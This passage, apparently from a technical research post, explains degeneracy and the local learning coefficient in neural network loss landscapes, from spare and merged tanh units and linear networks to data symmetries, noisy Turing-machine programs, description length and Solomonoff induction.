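| Where these two lines cross | a₂²w₂² | 3/2 | 2 |
| Units merged | t⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| Where merged and switched-off lines cross | a₂²t⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |

The network computes the same function at all these places. The function alone therefore does not determine the LLC.

### Spare units in larger networks

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes, for any tanh network with one hidden layer, all the parameter settings that compute the same function. A setting is reducible if a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. This happens exactly when a hidden unit has zero incoming or outgoing weight, or when two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or one unit's are the negatives of the other's.

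If a network with ten hidden units needs all ten, the same function comes from 2¹⁰ × 10! (about 3.7 billion) isolated parameter settings, which differ only by swaps and sign flips of the units. If nine units are enough, all the equivalent settings form one connected set. While the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change to match another unit's. The other unit's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the spare unit, which leaves the other unit idle. Repeating this swaps units or reverses their signs without changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts proved that if half of the units are enough, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two equivalent settings.

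The set of reducible weight settings has zero volume, so random initial weights are almost never reducible. But trained weights are not drawn at random, and a network can also pass close to a reducible setting without reaching it.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on the LLC when spare units are merged with a useful unit or have all their weights at zero. These networks have one hidden layer, because "three-layer" counts the input and output layers. In the two-tanh example, the formula gives 5/4 for merging and 3/2 for zero weights, and both bounds equal the actual LLC.

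For tanh networks with one input, one output and no biases, the smaller of the two bounds equals the known learning coefficient λ, the lowest LLC of any solution. Adding 100 spare units to such a network adds 200 weights, which would raise λ by 100 if they were independent, but the formula gives an increase of only 5. Merging the spare units gives the lower value for up to eight of them, the two options tie at nine, and setting their weights to zero gives the lower value beyond that.

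With several inputs, the formula may give only an upper bound on the learning coefficient. Kurumadani compares it with known results for two linear layers with d × d matrices and a target of zero. Where all weights are zero, the bound is d²/2, but the learning coefficient is 3d²/8 for even d. For d = 2, the bound is 2 and the learning coefficient is 3/2, while eight independent parameters would give 4.

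### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

When the smaller network cannot fit the target perfectly, duplicating one of its units still gives a point with zero slope in the wider network, but that point may not be a minimum.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that the landscape of a fully connected network contains every critical point (where the slope is zero) of every narrower network of the same depth. They construct these points by replacing a unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights and splitting the original outgoing weights between them. Each added unit generally adds at least one flat direction, whatever the training data. The principle extends Fukumizu and Amari's (2000) result for networks with one hidden layer.

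Duplicating neurons may not account for every critical point that carries over from a narrower network to a wider one. *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (2025) shows that some critical points carry over regardless of the sample but do not come from the known constructions.

The tanh example shows when a duplicated solution is a minimum. Suppose that the best single unit, a·tanh(wx), leaves an error e(x), its output minus the right answer. Let C be the average of e(x)·x²·tanh″(wx) over the data. If we duplicate the unit and move the copies apart with S = P = 0, the loss changes by approximately

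(C·a₁a₂/a)·t².

If C/a is positive, the loss rises when the two copies' outgoing weights, a₁ and a₂, have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. If C/a is negative, the reverse is true. The merged line therefore has stretches of minima and stretches of saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

On a stretch of minima, the loss now rises like t² instead of t⁴. If the single unit was at an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is 3/2, the same as on the switched-off line. λ is therefore 5/4 only if one unit can fit the target exactly, so even this degeneracy of the weights depends partly on the task.

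With several inputs, a matrix takes the place of C/a. Ding, Li and Sun call this matrix the inner Hessian in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), and use it to classify the points produced by splitting a unit. If the inner Hessian at an ordinary minimum has both positive and negative curvature, splitting the unit gives only saddle points. If all its curvatures have the same sign, splitting gives some minima and some saddle points. Splitting a unit at a saddle point always gives saddle points.

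Wide networks can come close to narrow solutions during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network with 500 hidden units. Its loss stalled while its output closely matched that of the best network with one hidden unit, and it later settled on a function that matched the best network with three. They also trained a ReLU network with 400 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. When progress had almost stopped, they removed units with very small weights and merged those with similar incoming weights, which left 58 units. After a little more training, the reduced network stalled at the same loss and agreed with the original on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. Both experiments started from small weights, and the digit comparison was made during a pause in training rather than at the end.

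Training seems to end rarely with exact duplicate units in more typical networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden units on a task with two inputs. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended with duplicated units. Adding biases eliminated almost all of these cases.

Many of the runs with biases instead entered long channels near the lines of duplicates. In a channel, the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. In the notation of the example, P can stay fixed as t goes to zero, so the pair approximates the new function x·tanh′(wx). The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the channel looks like a flat minimum.

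### Three sources of degeneracy and the case for modularity

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithms a network's weights implement, and weights that don't affect the output make this harder. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) classify degeneracy by what happens inside a network as it processes its training data. To count only weight changes that preserve the network's function on that data, they replace the usual loss with the average squared difference between the changed network's outputs and those of the trained network.

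They describe three sources:

- **Dependent activations.** If the output of one unit in a layer is always a weighted sum of the others' outputs, the next layer can get the same information in several ways. Each such relation gives as many free directions as the next layer has units.
- **Dependent gradients.** If some combination of a layer's inputs has no first-order effect on the final output, the weights that produce it have zero curvature. They may still affect the loss at higher order.
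- **Synchronised ReLUs.** If k units fire on exactly the same examples, the network can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. This gives up to k² free directions, including the k generic rescalings. Units that always fire are a special case.

Merged tanh units have both kinds of dependence. Because their activations are equal, a₁ and a₂ can change without affecting the loss as long as their sum stays the same. Their gradients are proportional, so the loss has zero curvature along t, although it still rises like t⁴. A switched-off unit has zero gradient at its input whatever its incoming weight, so changing w₂ doesn't affect the loss.

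Attention heads can also be synchronised, meaning that two heads attend to the same positions throughout the data. The weights can then shift content from one head to the other without changing their combined output on that data. For a pair of heads with 64-dimensional values, this can add 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions to those that exist at generic weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that modular networks, whose parts interact little, should be more degenerate. If two parts do not interact, the weights can move along the free directions of both at once, so the numbers of free directions add. Interaction can prevent this. At the centre of the cross u²v², for example, either u or v can change without raising the loss, but changing both raises it.

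When one part of a network passes variables to another, the first part's parameters can change without interfering with the second only if those variables stay the same. Each connection therefore removes some of the parameters' freedom to change, and weaker connections remove less. In one approximate formula, with a loss tolerance of 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 counts fully, one of strength 0.1 counts half, and one of strength 0.01 doesn't count at all.

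The argument holds the weights between the parts fixed, so it leaves out any freedom that comes from changing them. It also assumes other things are equal, but non-modular solutions might be more degenerate for another reason, or a task might have no good modular solution.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, tested a method derived from these ideas. The method removes directions in a layer's activity that do not vary or do not affect the next layer, then rotates the rest to reduce the number of interactions between layers. The paper compared this method with principal component analysis, which chooses directions by how much the activity varies along them.

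On small image classifiers, the method needed fewer interactions to preserve accuracy, in every layer and for all five seeds. On transformers trained on modular addition, it needed fewer interactions across the attention layer for all five seeds, but for only three seeds across the next layer. An algorithm for finding modules worked on some of these networks, but not reliably. On the language model GPT2-small, the gains were small and noisy, and the directions were no easier to interpret.

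These results support the method on small networks, but they do not show whether modularity lowers the LLC. Testing this would require comparing the LLCs of more and less modular networks with similar losses.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also draws on research into degeneracy. Its method splits a network's weights into components and looks for a small set that is enough to process each input. The components left out are degenerate for that input, though the network may need them for others.

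## How can regularities in the data create degeneracy?

As in the thermometer example, the same network can have different LLCs on different data. This happens when an input is unused in the data, and it can happen when the task is simpler than the network could handle. It is less clear whether a symmetry of the data has the same effect, because an appealing argument for such an effect fails in the simplest models.

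### Unused inputs

Linear regression with two inputs predicts ux₁ + vx₂. Suppose the right answer is 3x₁ + 5x₂, so the errors in the two weights are a = u − 3 and b = v − 5. The loss is the average of (ax₁ + bx₂)². For the independent inputs used earlier, this is the bowl a² + b², with λ = 1. If x₂ is zero in every example, the loss is a², so v can take any value without changing it, and λ = 1/2.

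In general, if the inputs vary in r independent directions, linear regression has λ = r/2, however many inputs there are. The two matching thermometers were another case with r = 1. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to singular learning theory, uses linear regression as its example of a regular model, but linear regression is regular only if the inputs vary in every direction. (RLCT, or real log canonical threshold, is algebraic geometry's name for λ.) When they do, changing the right answers moves the bowl without changing its shape, so λ stays the same.

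The way people encode the data can also create an exact relation between inputs. Suppose a model has a bias and seven inputs for the days of the week, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. The seven inputs always add up to 1, so raising all their weights by some amount and lowering the bias by the same amount doesn't change the model's output. As a result, λ = 7/2 even though the model has eight parameters. A different encoding would remove this flat direction, but collecting more data would not.

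An unused input leaves part of the network's function undetermined, unlike a generic symmetry. If x₂ later takes the value 2, models with v = 0 and v = 5 give predictions that differ by 10. Plain gradient descent never changes v, because the gradient with respect to v is proportional to x₂, which is zero in every training example. The seed that set the initial weights therefore also determines how the model treats the new input. Weight decay would instead shrink v towards zero.

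In a network with hidden layers, an unused input leaves one weight free to vary for every unit in the first layer. Later layers can also have unused inputs, for example when a ReLU in the previous layer never fires on the data.

### One model, two kinds of data

Data can also affect λ when every input varies. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) illustrates this with a model that describes data as a mixture of two bell curves of variance 1. Its three parameters are the two means and the share of the data from the first curve. If the data come from two different curves, λ = 3/2, as in a regular model with three parameters, but if they come from a single curve, λ = 3/4.

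The reason is the same as for merged tanh units. When both means equal the true mean, the share can take any value without changing the distribution. Moving the means a distance t apart while keeping their weighted average fixed changes the distribution only in proportion to t². If P is the error in the weighted average, the loss rises like P² + t⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4.

Drton and Plummer tested the theory on simulated data by calculating the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the data, averaged over its possible parameter values. Twice the logarithm of the ratio between this and the probability under the true distribution should fall by about 2λ when log n rises by 1. They simulated 200 data sets at each of six sample sizes from 50 to 100. The slope was −2.98 for data from two curves centred at −2 and 2, where the theory predicts −3, and −1.62 for data from one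 curve, where it predicts −1.5.

A statistician who wants to know how many curves the data contain needs λ to penalise the larger models correctly, but λ depends on the number of curves in the data. Drton and Plummer deal with this circularity by averaging the penalties for the possible numbers of curves, with weights that depend on the data.

### Two linear layers and a simple target

Linear networks show the same effect, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their λ. For example, a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs multiplies the input x by a matrix V and then by a matrix U, so it computes UVx with 32 parameters. The inputs vary in all four directions, and the correct output is Bx for some fixed 4 × 4 matrix B.

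The rank of B is the number of independent combinations of the inputs that the correct outputs depend on. If the rank is 4, all the information in the inputs matters. If it is 1, each output is a multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs, as when a single underlying cause drives all four outputs. If it is 0, the correct outputs are always zero.

A bowl with 32 parameters would have λ = 16. The generic symmetry, which inserts an invertible matrix g and its inverse between the layers, provides 16 flat directions and lowers λ to at most 8. A network with a single 4 × 4 matrix and no hidden layer also has λ = 8, whatever its target, because it is linear regression with 16 weights. The reduction from the symmetry therefore only offsets the 16 extra parameters that come from writing one matrix as a product of two.

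Hitchcock and Hoogland restate Aoyagi's formula for any number of layers and any widths. For the 4 × 4 network, let r be the rank of the target and s = 4 − r the spare rank. The formula then becomes

λ = r(8 − r)/2 + (3s² + δ)/8,

where δ is 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even.

| Rank of target | Part from matching the target | Part from the spare rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
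| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Both parts of the formula count constraints. A 4 × 4 matrix of rank r has r(8 − r) degrees of freedom, and the network must match each one. The spare rank acts like a smaller network with s × s matrices whose output must be zero. In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) proved that the problem splits into these two parts. They also showed that λ in a linear network is half the smallest number of independent constraints that define a family of solutions. In other models, such as the one with loss w⁴, half that number is only an upper bound on λ.

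We can use this result to check the table. If the target has rank 4, U and V must both be invertible. V can be any invertible matrix, which gives 16 free parameters, and U must then equal BV⁻¹. The other 16 of the 32 parameters are constrained, so λ = 16/2 = 8. Inserting a suitable g turns any solution into any other, so the generic symmetry accounts for all the degeneracy.

If the target has rank 0, the product UV must be zero. Setting U to zero achieves this with 16 constraints, which would again give λ = 8, but other solutions need fewer. If V has rank k, its outputs span k of the four hidden dimensions. Restricting V to rank k takes (4 − k)² constraints, and making U zero on those k dimensions takes another 4k. For k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the totals are 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16. The smallest is 12, so λ = 6. In these solutions, the outputs of V span two hidden dimensions and U depends only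 on the other two.

For a spare rank of s, the total is (s − k)² + sk. Its minimum is 3s²/4, at k = s/2. If s is odd, s/2 is not a whole number, and the total at the nearest whole numbers is 1/4 larger. Halving this extra 1/4 adds 1/8 to λ, which explains δ.

Ranks 3 and 4 have the same λ but differ in degeneracy. When the rank is 3, the spare part is the network uvx with target 0, whose solutions form a cross. In suitable coordinates, the loss near the centre of the cross behaves like a sum of 15 squared coordinates plus u²v². This gives λ = 15/2 + 1/2 = 8 and m = 2, so the region of nearly optimal parameters is larger than at rank 4 by a logarithmic factor.

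Apart from this last case, each step down in rank also lowers λ below the value that symmetry explains. The same happens when the layers have different widths. For a network with three inputs, three hidden units and five outputs, Drton and Plummer list λ as 15/2 for a target of rank 3 and 9/2 for a target of rank 0. Unused inputs can lower λ further. If one of the four inputs in the 4 × 4 network is always zero, λ for the zero target drops from 6 to 5.

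*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* compared such theoretical values with estimates from sampling, for networks with six inputs, six outputs and a target of rank 3. For three, four, five and six hidden units, the theoretical values of λ are 13.5, 15, 16 and 17, and the average estimates were 13.44, 14.69, 15.74 and 16.53. Going from three to six hidden units adds 36 weights, which would raise λ by 18 if they were all independent, but λ rises by 3.5.

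### How far the linear result extends

How much a simple target lowers λ depends on the architecture. If we add more layers of 4 × 4 matrices, λ for a target of rank 4 stays at 8. For a target of rank 0, the formula of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi gives 6 with two layers, 5.5 with three, and 5 with four or more. The gap between the simplest and the most complex target therefore grows with depth up to four layers, then stays the same.

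Widening the hidden layer has the opposite effect. In the two-layer network with a target of rank 0, λ is 6 with four hidden units, 7 with five, 7.5 with six, and 8 with seven or more, which is the same as for a target of rank 4. Restricting the rank of V takes more constraints when V is larger, so the solutions that needed fewer constraints in the narrow network lose their advantage. *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* (2026) gives a formula for two layers of any widths, in which the largest width no longer affects λ once its spare width exceeds the sum of the other two. A simple target therefore does not make every network more degenerate than its symmetries do.

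Linear networks are also unusual in that λ never falls below half the number of constraints, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". For merged tanh units and mixtures of bell curves, λ does fall below this bound, because of their t⁴ terms. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore warn against extrapolating results from linear networks to other models.

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC of any solution, and other solutions for the same target can have higher ones. For the 4 × 4 network with target zero, a solution where U is zero and V is invertible has an LLC of 8, while one where both have rank 2 has an LLC of 6. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) examines a network with three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and a target of rank 1, and finds LLCs of 7, 7 and 10.5 at three different solutions.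 A simple target makes more degenerate solutions available, but whether the network reaches one depends on training.

### Can a symmetry of the data become a flat direction?

Data have a symmetry if some transformation of the inputs leaves their distribution the same. For example, a cloud of points that is equally dense in every direction around its centre looks the same after any rotation. An informal argument suggests that such a symmetry should make a network degenerate:

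1. Transforming the inputs leaves the data distribution unchanged.
2. A model that matches this distribution exactly must have the same symmetry.
3. The model can imitate the transformation, meaning that some change to its weights has the same effect as transforming the input.
4. Making that change to the weights therefore leaves the model's distribution unchanged. If the transformation can be as small as we like, as a rotation can, the equivalent weights form a continuous path.

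It is often easy to reproduce the effect of transforming the input by changing the weights instead. For example, a fully connected network first multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If we rotate the input with a matrix R, the result is WRx. We get the same result if we leave the input alone and replace W with WR.

The conclusion is the weak point because the argument shows only that the changed weights are also a solution, not that they differ from the original weights.

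A symmetry of the data need not create degeneracy, because it may leave the best parameters unchanged. Suppose that the model is a two-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction and an unknown mean (a, b), and that the data come from such a distribution centred at the origin. The data are symmetric under rotation, and rotating the points has the same effect on the model as rotating its mean in the opposite direction, so every step of the argument applies. But the best mean is (0, 0), which rotation leaves in place. The loss is (a² + b²)/2, an ordinary bowl with λ = 1, just as it would be for data centred anywhere else. The symmetry makes the bowl round, but the loss still curves upward in every direction from its minimum.

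The same problem affects a large class of models called exponential families. These have the form

p(x|θ) ∝ exp(θ·T(x)),

where T(x) is a list of fixed features of the input and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, different weights always give different distributions. A change to θ that leaves the distribution the same must then leave θ itself the same, so there is no path of equivalent weights. The model is regular, so λ = d/2 whether or not the data are symmetric. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, there is a flat direction, but it exists for asymmetric data too.

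A weaker version of the argument, which claims only that the symmetry lowers the rank of the Hessian, fails. The Hessian of an exponential family is the covariance matrix of its features, which has full rank unless some weighted sum of the features is constant, and the symmetry does not reduce this rank. A lower rank would matter because the rank limits λ. Muta and Imaizumi use the fact that suitable coordinates turn the loss near a minimum into a sum of ρ squares, where ρ is the rank, plus a remainder with no curvature. The squares account for the lower bound of ρ/2 given earlier. For an analytic loss, the remainder rises no faster than a fourth power, so λ is also at most ρ/2 + (d − ρ)/4. Each reduction of the rank by one would therefore lower this upper bound by 1/4.

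### Symmetry with learned features

Neural networks learn their features, so a second version of the argument replaces T(x) with features that depend on further weights θ₂. Two solutions can represent the same symmetric distribution even though transforming the input only mixes the learned features with each other in the first solution and not in the second. The argument implies that the first solution should be more degenerate.

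This does not repair the argument by itself, because the proposed flat direction changes only θ, the weights on the features, and keeps θ₂ fixed. With fixed features the model is an exponential family again, so the earlier objection applies. A new flat direction has to change the features.

Such directions do exist. Consider a network with two inputs that computes

(p·x)² + (q·x)²,

where p and q are arrows of length 1. The network's only parameters are the angles of the two arrows. If the right answer is 1.5x₁² + 0.5x₂², the arrows must point at 30° and −30°, apart from swapping them or reversing their directions. Both angles are constrained, and λ = 1.

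Now suppose the right answer is x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin, which stays the same when the input rotates. By Pythagoras' theorem, any two perpendicular arrows give this answer exactly, so they can rotate together without changing the output, and only the angle between them matters. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the loss is proportional to the squared cosine of that angle, and λ = 1/2.

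This flat direction comes from the symmetry of the task. It disappears when the right answer is 1.5x₁² + 0.5x₂², so it is not a generic symmetry, and the network needs both arrows, so it does not come from an idle or duplicate feature. The argument works here because the sum of the two features is symmetric but neither feature is symmetric alone, so rotating the weights leads to a different solution. Rotating the mean of the normal distribution led back to the same one.

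Symmetry can also create degeneracy by making the task simpler. Suppose the network computes x₁² + x₂² + c(p·x)², with a learned weight c and a single arrow p. If the right answer is x₁² + x₂², c must be zero, and p can then point in any direction. This freedom has the same effect on λ as the rotating pair, but it comes from an unused feature, as in the previous section.

Both examples require a continuous symmetry and an exact fit. A mirror symmetry of the data can only produce separate copies of a solution, which do not affect λ. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they cannot exactly fit a rotationally symmetric target unless it is constant, and for them this kind of flat direction can only be approximate.

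When a model cannot fit symmetric data, it may instead have a path of equally good solutions that represent different distributions. Suppose the data points lie evenly around a large ring, and the model describes them as two round clusters of equal size on opposite sides of the centre. The best distance between the clusters is fixed, but every angle gives the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues note more generally that equally good parameters may compute different functions unless the network achieves the best possible loss. This is one reason they replace the usual loss with one under which rotating the clusters would not count as a free direction.

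In the ring example, the path of equally good solutions reflects a real symmetry of the data, but the position of the clusters does not. A training run from random weights will settle on some angle, and another seed may lead to a different one.

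## Does a simpler learned program mean a more degenerate solution?

Rotational symmetry is only one kind of regularity. Arithmetic and grammar also make data regular, because a short algorithm can replace a long list of answers. According to the most ambitious account of degeneracy, a network that implements a short algorithm needs precise values for only a few of its weights, and the rest are free to vary, which lowers the LLC. If this account is right, degeneracy measures how simple the learned algorithm is.

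### A rule and a lookup table

A model that learns a short algorithm can still have unused weights that can't change without raising the loss. Suppose the right answer is 2x for x = 1, 2, …, 10, and a model predicts px + t_x, where p is a slope and t_x is a separate stored number for each x. The model can fit the data with a rule (p = 2 and every t_x = 0) or by memorising the answers (p = 0 and t_x = 2x). The rule is much shorter to describe, but both solutions lie on the same line of perfect solutions. The ten errors px + t_x − 2x can vary independently, so λ = 5 everywhere on that line. The rule is no more degenerate than memorising, because changing any one stored number would still make an answer wrong.

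If we add a switch g, the model predicts px + g·t_x. With g = 1, the memorised solution still has λ = 5. With p = 2 and g = 0, the stored numbers can take any values. Only p and g are constrained, so λ = 1. The shorter solution is now more degenerate because the architecture can disconnect the stored numbers, which the rule doesn't use. In ordinary networks, a hidden unit's outgoing weights can switch off its incoming weights in the same way.

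### Do networks learn programs?

Zach Furman, a co-author of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, argues for the first part of the account in the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). Furman hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data. The essay defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, like the logic gates in a circuit. Every network's architecture has this form, so the claim is about the further structure that training creates in the weights.

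Furman suggests that the functions networks learn break down into small steps, and one argument for this uses parameter counts. Any continuous scheme for approximating arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs within an error ε needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With 20 inputs, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, that is about ten billion parameters, and a large photograph has about a million inputs. Networks succeed with far fewer parameters than this formula would require, so the functions they learn must be special in some way. Furman acknowledges that this argument alone can't establish that the functions break down into small steps, but deep networks can represent some functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones.

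Furman also cites networks whose algorithms researchers have worked out. One small transformer learned addition modulo 113 from a fraction of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and only much later got the others right. By then it represented numbers as angles on a circle and added them with trigonometric identities. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a unit that responds to dog heads gets strong inputs from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

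Such clear cases are rare, and most networks look far messier. Furman replies that neuroscientists who probed the transistors of a microprocessor running Atari games would not find its programs either, even though it runs them. This is a fair answer, but it also means that a failure to find programs in a network can't count against the hypothesis. Furman also says that the examples show what networks can learn, not what they always learn.

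Another objection is that every program computes a function, so "program search" may be only a new name for function fitting. The hypothesis is distinct only if learning favours simple programs over other solutions that fit equally well. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity for trained networks, and Furman looks to singular learning theory to help develop one.

### Turning programs into a landscape

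*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) starts with ordinary programs instead of looking for programs inside networks. It places them in a continuous parameter space, where each correct program is a minimum of a loss. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) works out how the landscape around such a minimum depends on the program.

The programs are Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. For each pair of symbol and internal state, a rule specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether to move left, move right or stay. The paper's main example, detectA, reads a string of As and Bs and should end in the state "accept" if the string contains an A. It has three symbols, including the blank, and two states, so its table has six rules.

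To make the table continuous, Murfet and Troiani replace each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values. Each rule then has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the move, which gives 30 parameters. A second machine simulates the table for a fixed number of steps and draws a new random value each time it uses an entry. An ordinary program is a point where every probability is 0 or 1. Near such a point, each parameter wᵢ is the probability of reading one entry as a particular wrong value.

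For a correct program, the loss rises in proportion, up to constant factors, to the average squared probability of a wrong answer. When misreadings are rare, this is approximately

H(w) ≈ average over inputs x of (g₁(x)w₁ + … + g₃₀(x)w₃₀)².

Here gᵢ(x) counts the places in the simulation where misreading i, on its own, would make the answer to x wrong.

H has the same form as the linear regression loss in the previous section, with the counts gᵢ(x) in place of the inputs. A misreading that never matters acts like an unused input, and two misreadings that always have proportional effects act like the matching thermometers. Murfet and Troiani prove that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues exactly when no misreading's effects are a weighted sum of the others'. They also express all the higher derivatives of H in terms of combinations of misreadings. In this model, the geometry therefore depends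 on how errors in different parts of the program affect its answers.

The detectA experiment used the six strings of one or two letters and ran the program for two steps. Only four of the 30 directions were curved. One corresponds to the entry that keeps the machine in "accept" when it reads an A, and misreading that entry gives the wrong answer for A, AA and AB. Of the 26 flat directions, 24 are misreadings that never cause a wrong answer on their own. The other two make one misreading more likely and another less likely, which would require a negative probability, so no actual noisy program lies along them.

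However, the number of curved directions can't exceed the number of test strings. With six strings, any correct program would have at least 24 flat directions in this space, so most of the flatness comes from the small test set.

Other features of a program also affect the geometry. If a program uses separate rules for two groups of inputs, no input depends on both sets of rules, so the mixed second derivatives between their parameters are zero. These zeros form a visible pattern in the Hessian, but they need not change λ.

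Error correction has a more direct effect. Suppose that only d′ of the misreadings can occur and that the program still gives the right answer after any C of them. A wrong answer then takes at least C + 1 misreadings, so the loss has no terms below the power 2(C + 1), and Murfet and Troiani prove that

λ ≤ d′ / (2(C + 1)).

For the 24 harmless misreadings in detectA, C = 1 and the bound is 6, compared with 12 for a bowl-shaped minimum. The bound does not extend to the full space of 30 parameters, partly because no later step can correct an error in the final state.

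This result implies that a longer program could be more degenerate than a shorter one, because it tolerates more errors. For example, a standard way to correct errors is to repeat a computation and take a majority vote, which makes the program longer.

These differences affect which program a Bayesian learner favours, even when the programs give identical answers. If two correct programs have LLCs of 2 and 3, the posterior odds in favour of the first grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples n. With limited data, lower-order terms can outweigh this effect, and the posterior can temporarily favour a slightly wrong program with a low LLC. Murfet and Troiani call this view "structural Bayesianism", because the posterior depends on how a model computes its answers as well as on what they are. They prove their theorems for noisy Turing machines and offer the extension to neural networks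 as a hypothesis.

### The same program on another machine

The geometry depends on both the program and the machine that runs it. Murfet and Troiani imagine a simulator that recognises part of a program, skips it and returns a stored answer. Errors in the skipped rules then have no effect on the output, so the parameters for those rules are free to vary, even though the rules are the same.

Program length also depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program for any output by at most a constant, because a translator between them has a fixed length. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable guarantee for the geometry.

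Different programs for the same task could also differ in degeneracy. The paper gives two rule tables for detectA and compares them along one parameter, where they have the same curvature, but it does not calculate the full LLC of either. The two tanh units are an example from an ordinary network, since merging them gives a lower LLC than switching one off.

In a neural network, the architecture takes the place of the simulator. The disturbance also differs, because a changed weight keeps its new value throughout a computation, while the noisy machine draws a new value at every use. Murfet and Troiani expect the LLC to be linked to program length in many continuous versions of programs, because unused parts of the code often leave parameters free. But they expect most such versions to reveal nothing deeper about a program's structure.

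### Degeneracy as description length

A different line of work replaces program length with the number of bits needed to transmit data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* considers a sender and a receiver who share a model architecture. The sender transmits a description of one model, then the data, encoded using that model's predictions. Describing the model more precisely takes more bits but shortens the encoded data.

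The best compromise is to describe the model precisely enough to keep its excess loss around 1/n. Over n examples, the imprecision then costs only a constant number of bits. The code gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more of the parameter space, and a model's description has length

log(total volume / V(1/n)).

V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so this length is about λ log n. With a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits.

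Unlike the results on Turing machines, this theorem covers a broad class of statistical models, including neural networks that meet its technical conditions and can represent the true distribution. But "simple" here means easy to specify to someone who already has the architecture. The code is designed to assign short descriptions to large volumes, and the proof does not require the model to implement a short algorithm.

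### Solomonoff's distribution

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) relates λ to programs in a general-purpose language. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed assigning each string z a probability M(z), the probability that a universal computer fed random bits would begin its output with z. M(z) is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with z, where length is the number of bits the program has read by the time it has printed z, so strings that short programs can print are more likely.

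Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that imitates a Bayesian model. It generates the first example using the parameters at the centre of the whole parameter space. It then moves through a sequence of randomly chosen cells, each smaller than the last and inside it, and generates further examples from their centres. The cells shrink fast enough that using the centre instead of another point in the cell changes the log-probability of example t by at most 1/t². These changes add up to at most π²/6, however many examples there are. The probability the program gives any dataset is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's marginal likelihood.

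M includes this program, which gives the main theorem:

−log M(data) ≤ n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

Here L is the average loss of the best parameters on the data. The constant covers the length of the program, including its description of the architecture, and does not grow with n.

The construction requires a bounded parameter space, finitely many outcomes that each have a probability above some positive minimum, and a limit on how fast those probabilities change with the parameters. The formula with λ also requires independent examples and Watanabe's conditions, including an analytic loss. A tanh network with bounded weights can satisfy these conditions, so the theorem is not restricted to specially built models.

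However, the theorem gives only an upper bound, and other programs may describe the data in fewer bits. Suppose some program computes the true distribution exactly. M includes that program, and its length is fixed, while λ log n keeps growing. With enough data, the exact program gives the shorter description whenever λ is positive. λ therefore measures the information needed to locate a good solution within a given architecture when nothing else is known about its location, rather than the length of the shortest program.

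The theorem also uses the lowest LLC of any optimal solution. It does not establish which algorithm a particular trained network implements, or whether gradient descent finds the most degenerate solution.

### Compressing language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* also gives an informal argument about quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. With a grid of spacing h, each cell has volume h^d. If a cell must be no larger than the region V(ε), each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits. More degenerate solutions have a smaller λ, so they should tolerate coarser rounding.

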